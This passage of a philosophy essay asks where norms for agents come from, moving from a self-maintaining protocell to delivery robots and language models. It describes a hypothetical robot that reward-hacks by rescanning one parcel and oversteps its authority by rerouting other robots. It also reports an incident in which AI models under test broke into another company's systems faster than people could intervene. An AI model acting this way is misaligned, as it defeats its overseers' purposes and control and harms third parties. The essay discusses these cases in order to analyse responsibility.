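The cell has one variable, A, and one fatal limit, which follows from its chemistry. The limit depends on the food supply, F, and when F is below about 1.1, the cell can't survive at any value of A. A cell at A = 1.5 is past the limit but still alive. Barandiaran and Egbert call this condition *precarious*, because the cell will die unless its environment changes. A food level just above 1.56 would save it, but a cell that had shrunk to A = 1 would need more than 2.15. They measure how urgent the need is by the smallest steady rise in food that would save the cell, and call the pattern of these values the *normative field*. No rise in food can save a cell that has shrunk too far, for example because its membrane can't let food in fast enough.

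Barandiaran and Egbert study behaviour by letting the cell swim. One version imitates the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight for a while and then turns in a random direction. The other always heads directly towards more food. On their account, a cell follows its norm to the extent that its movements change the food supply in the way the field requires.

The norm doesn't require a cell to maximise anything. With food at 1.4, a cell at 2 and a cell at 7 will both live, and neither has to reach 7.57. If A were the cell's objective, the smaller cell would have a large shortfall without having crossed the limit. A cell can also cross the limit without any shortfall. Suppose a cell at 1.5 always swims to wherever some chemical is most concentrated, and the chemical resembles food but doesn't nourish it. The cell perfectly maximises how much of the chemical it finds, but it dies. Neither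 this failure nor the one involving the cap on deliveries requires a second value.

The failure also seems to be the cell's own, since no council or designer chose the limit. By contrast, according to Barandiaran and Egbert, the norms for artificial systems have so far always come from a designer, a user or an observer. A delivery robot with a flat battery stops, but it doesn't fall apart, and someone can recharge it later.

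Survival and function can set conflicting standards even for living things. A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, because its barbed sting tears out of its body. By the standard of self-maintenance, stinging the bear is one of the worst things it could do. But the sting has protected the colony, which is what natural selection favoured stings for doing. Barandiaran and Egbert would give priority to the individual's present organisation, whereas Millikan would look to the history of the sting. We can't determine which standard to apply from the bee's behaviour alone.

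Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, object that no facts can ground norms, including facts about survival. When we say that a bacterium is searching for sugar, they think we are interpreting its movements, not reporting a further fact about it. Barandiaran and Egbert are aware that Hume saw no valid way to derive how a thing ought to be from how it is. They reply, with Kant in mind, that norms come from the conditions that make a thing possible. But this seems to establish only that the cell needs more food *if* it is to survive, which is the kind of "ought" that Finlay accepted without accepting any norm. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, and it goes out if it gets too cool. Unlike the swimming cell, it can't look for fuel, but it isn't obvious that being able to do so turns a need into a duty.

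### The purposes of the people it acts for

The most natural source of a standard for a machine is whoever uses it. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* discusses systems such as self-driving cars and nursing robots, which make decisions without constant human input but aren't advanced enough to be responsible for those decisions. She treats these systems as *moral proxies*, which decide on behalf of human beings. On this view, their choices are good or bad by the standard of human judgement.

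In Thoma's main example, a computerised rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The centre's objective is the number of lives saved, with every life counting equally, so it chooses the second accident, where it saves 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 people on average. It would still choose the second accident if the chance of saving three were only 34 per cent, because the average would be 1.02. Thoma expects that many human coordinators, even with time to think, would choose the first accident in the original case, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

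The centre does not fall short of its maximum, and its designers haven't misjudged what matters. They could make it more cautious by giving the second and third lives less weight than the first. The standard theory explains in the same way why someone might prefer a certain £100 to an even chance of £300, since the first £100 may be worth more to her than the next £200. But lives are not worth less when there are more of them. The coordinator is cautious about value itself. Maximising an average does not allow for this attitude, but some alternatives to the standard theory do, such as Lara Buchak's.

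Whether the centre has failed depends on whose proxy it is. Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred independent cases like this one at once. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than half a per cent chance of saving fewer than 100, so caution now looks unreasonable. A program that always chooses the second therefore departs from the judgement of the coordinator it replaced but does what the designer would want. Thoma argues that, for the purpose of design, a system can't be a proxy for both, and that either choice has a drawback. If self-driving cars make cautious choices on behalf of their users, more people will almost certainly die overall, but if the cars take risks on behalf of designers or regulators, users have to live with decisions they would not have made.

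To Thoma, it seems unfair to hold designers responsible for extra deaths that result from users' caution, or to hold a user responsible for a gamble that makes sense only across thousands of cars. She does not blame the machine in either case. People are responsible for a failure by this standard, though it may be hard to determine which people.

Agents often maximise an objective that their designers got wrong. Suppose a delivery company counts a delivery whenever its robot scans a label at a customer's door, and the robot learns to scan one parcel 40 times on the same doorstep. If it can fit only 40 scans into a day, it has reached its maximum score with 39 parcels still in its hold. Engineers call this *reward hacking*. The robot has failed by the company's standard of getting parcels to customers, but it has made no mistake by the rule the company gave it. In *Asymmetric Communication*,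 Fenoglio (2026) compares such behaviour to metal fatigue in an aircraft, a real defect in something that doesn't want anything. He regards fixing it as quality control rather than negotiation with an agent.

The company may also limit what the robot is authorised to do. Suppose the robot is allowed to change its own route but not those of other robots, and it sends two of them down side streets to clear its way. It has exceeded its authority, so it fails by the company's standard whether it misunderstood its instructions or found that this was the best way to deliver more parcels.

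### Commitments that others keep track of

A community can also hold its members to what they say. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which players keep score of what each speaker is *committed* to and what she is *entitled* to claim. If a courier tells a customer that a parcel will arrive by noon, she also commits herself to its being on the van. The customer can ask how she knows. If she hasn't looked, she isn't entitled to her claim, but she is still committed to it, and he can hold it against her if the parcel is late. The standard comes from a shared practice, but the failure is hers because she made the claim and can be asked to answer for it.

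Fenoglio, drawing partly on Brandom, denies that language models are players in this game. They produce sentences that people can treat as moves, but only people decide whether a sentence is correct and answer for it, and a sentence has no standing unless someone takes it up. Suppose a customer reads in the robot's app that a parcel will arrive by noon, and it arrives at three. On Fenoglio's view, the message was wrong and the company owes the customer an apology, but the system that wrote the message didn't make a mistake, because it had never committed itself to anything.

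Fenoglio applies the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He describes the models as pursuing the test's objective by a route nobody had foreseen, faster than people could intervene. He considers this a serious loss of control, but thinks people were still responsible because they had set the objective, the permissions and the boundary. He is also unconvinced that groups of models create norms when they settle on shared conventions in experiments. In his view, these conventions are stable patterns that become norms only if people come to treat them as norms.

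Better models would not change Fenoglio's verdict. On his account, to make a commitment, someone must have a position in a practice where others can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements, and where she bears the consequences. He says that no behaviour could prove that a system has such a position, and that he intends his account to have this result. Even a model that could report accurately on its own internal states would only give people more material to assess.

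This protects his thesis from being refuted by the next model, but it also makes standing depend on what people do. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in the practice. If they could, the asymmetry would depend partly on current arrangements, which is in tension with his claim that it is not a contingent feature of today's technology. He can reply that a machine could never acquire standing by its own efforts. That is plausible, but it may be just as true of children, who become answerable for what they say because adults gradually start holding them to it.

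### Whether such standards bind the agent

The main objection to outside standards is that they can apply to an agent without binding it. A gardener can judge a dandelion by the standard for lawns, and a buyer can judge a chair by how well it burns. These judgements may be true and useful, but neither the dandelion nor the chair has done anything wrong. Sarma makes the same point about machines by distinguishing between evaluating a system against norms and governing it by them. If the objection succeeds, people have reason to be unhappy with a perfect maximiser that crosses the footpath, but the maximiser has not failed normatively.

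Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that something can follow or break a norm only if there is a difference between what seems right to it and what is right, and only if it can realise that it has made a mistake. In their example, a two-year-old who repeats swear words breaks a rule of polite speech, but she doesn't know there is anything better to say, so we can't yet judge her by that rule. On their view, children acquire this idea when others introduce them to shared practices. Afterwards they can follow rules alone, and even invent them. For example, someone who keeps spilling milk can notice this and hold the carton differently without anyone correcting her.

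A learning robot can do something similar when its score is at stake. If it expects to deliver 12 parcels by route A and delivers four because the drawbridge is up, it can learn from the difference that its estimate was wrong. If only parcels count, crossing the closed footpath produces no such signal, because the robot still delivers the 12 parcels it expected. So a robot that can detect errors only in its score can discover that it fell short, but not that it broke a rule. The objection is therefore strongest against the simplest maximisers. A more sophisticated one might still need to know about the rule, at least to predict when the council would impound it.

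One reply is that people can legitimately judge a thing by any standard that has a non-arbitrary connection to it. Pumping is connected to hearts in this way because it explains why hearts exist, whereas the standard for lawns has no such connection to dandelions. This explains why some outside standards are better than others, but it gives up the claim that failing the standard means doing wrong, since a heart can't do wrong.

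Another reply is that the council's rule binds the company, not the robot, and the company breaks it when the robot crosses. This matches the views of Thoma and Fenoglio, and presumably those of the council, which would send the fine to the company. The reply works less well if nobody could have foreseen the crossing, because the company may then have an excuse, and there may be nobody to blame. Acting on someone else's behalf also doesn't by itself free an agent from norms, since the closure binds a human courier who works for the company.

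The courier's case suggests a third reply, that the norms binding an agent often come from outside its objective. A tourist who drives on the left down Route 66 breaks American traffic law, even though he didn't make that law and may not care about it. He can't defend himself by saying that keeping to the right wasn't among his aims. So indifference can't be the reason the footpath rule doesn't bind the robot. The difference must be that the tourist can learn what the law requires, recognise that he has broken it and answer to the police officer who stops him.

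A machine can do some of this. Engineers can give the robot a map of closed paths and a record of its crossings, and it can consult both while delivering parcels remains its only objective. Suppose the council also licensed each robot, asked it to explain its crossings and suspended the licence if the explanation was poor. A robot that maximised deliveries over the year would have a reason to take part, since it couldn't deliver anything while suspended. Fenoglio might still say that the robot wasn't committing itself to anything, and Heras-Escribano and colleagues might doubt that it realised it had done wrong. But it would keep to the rule for the same reason as Holmes's bad man, who is bound by the law even though he cares only about what the courts will do to him.
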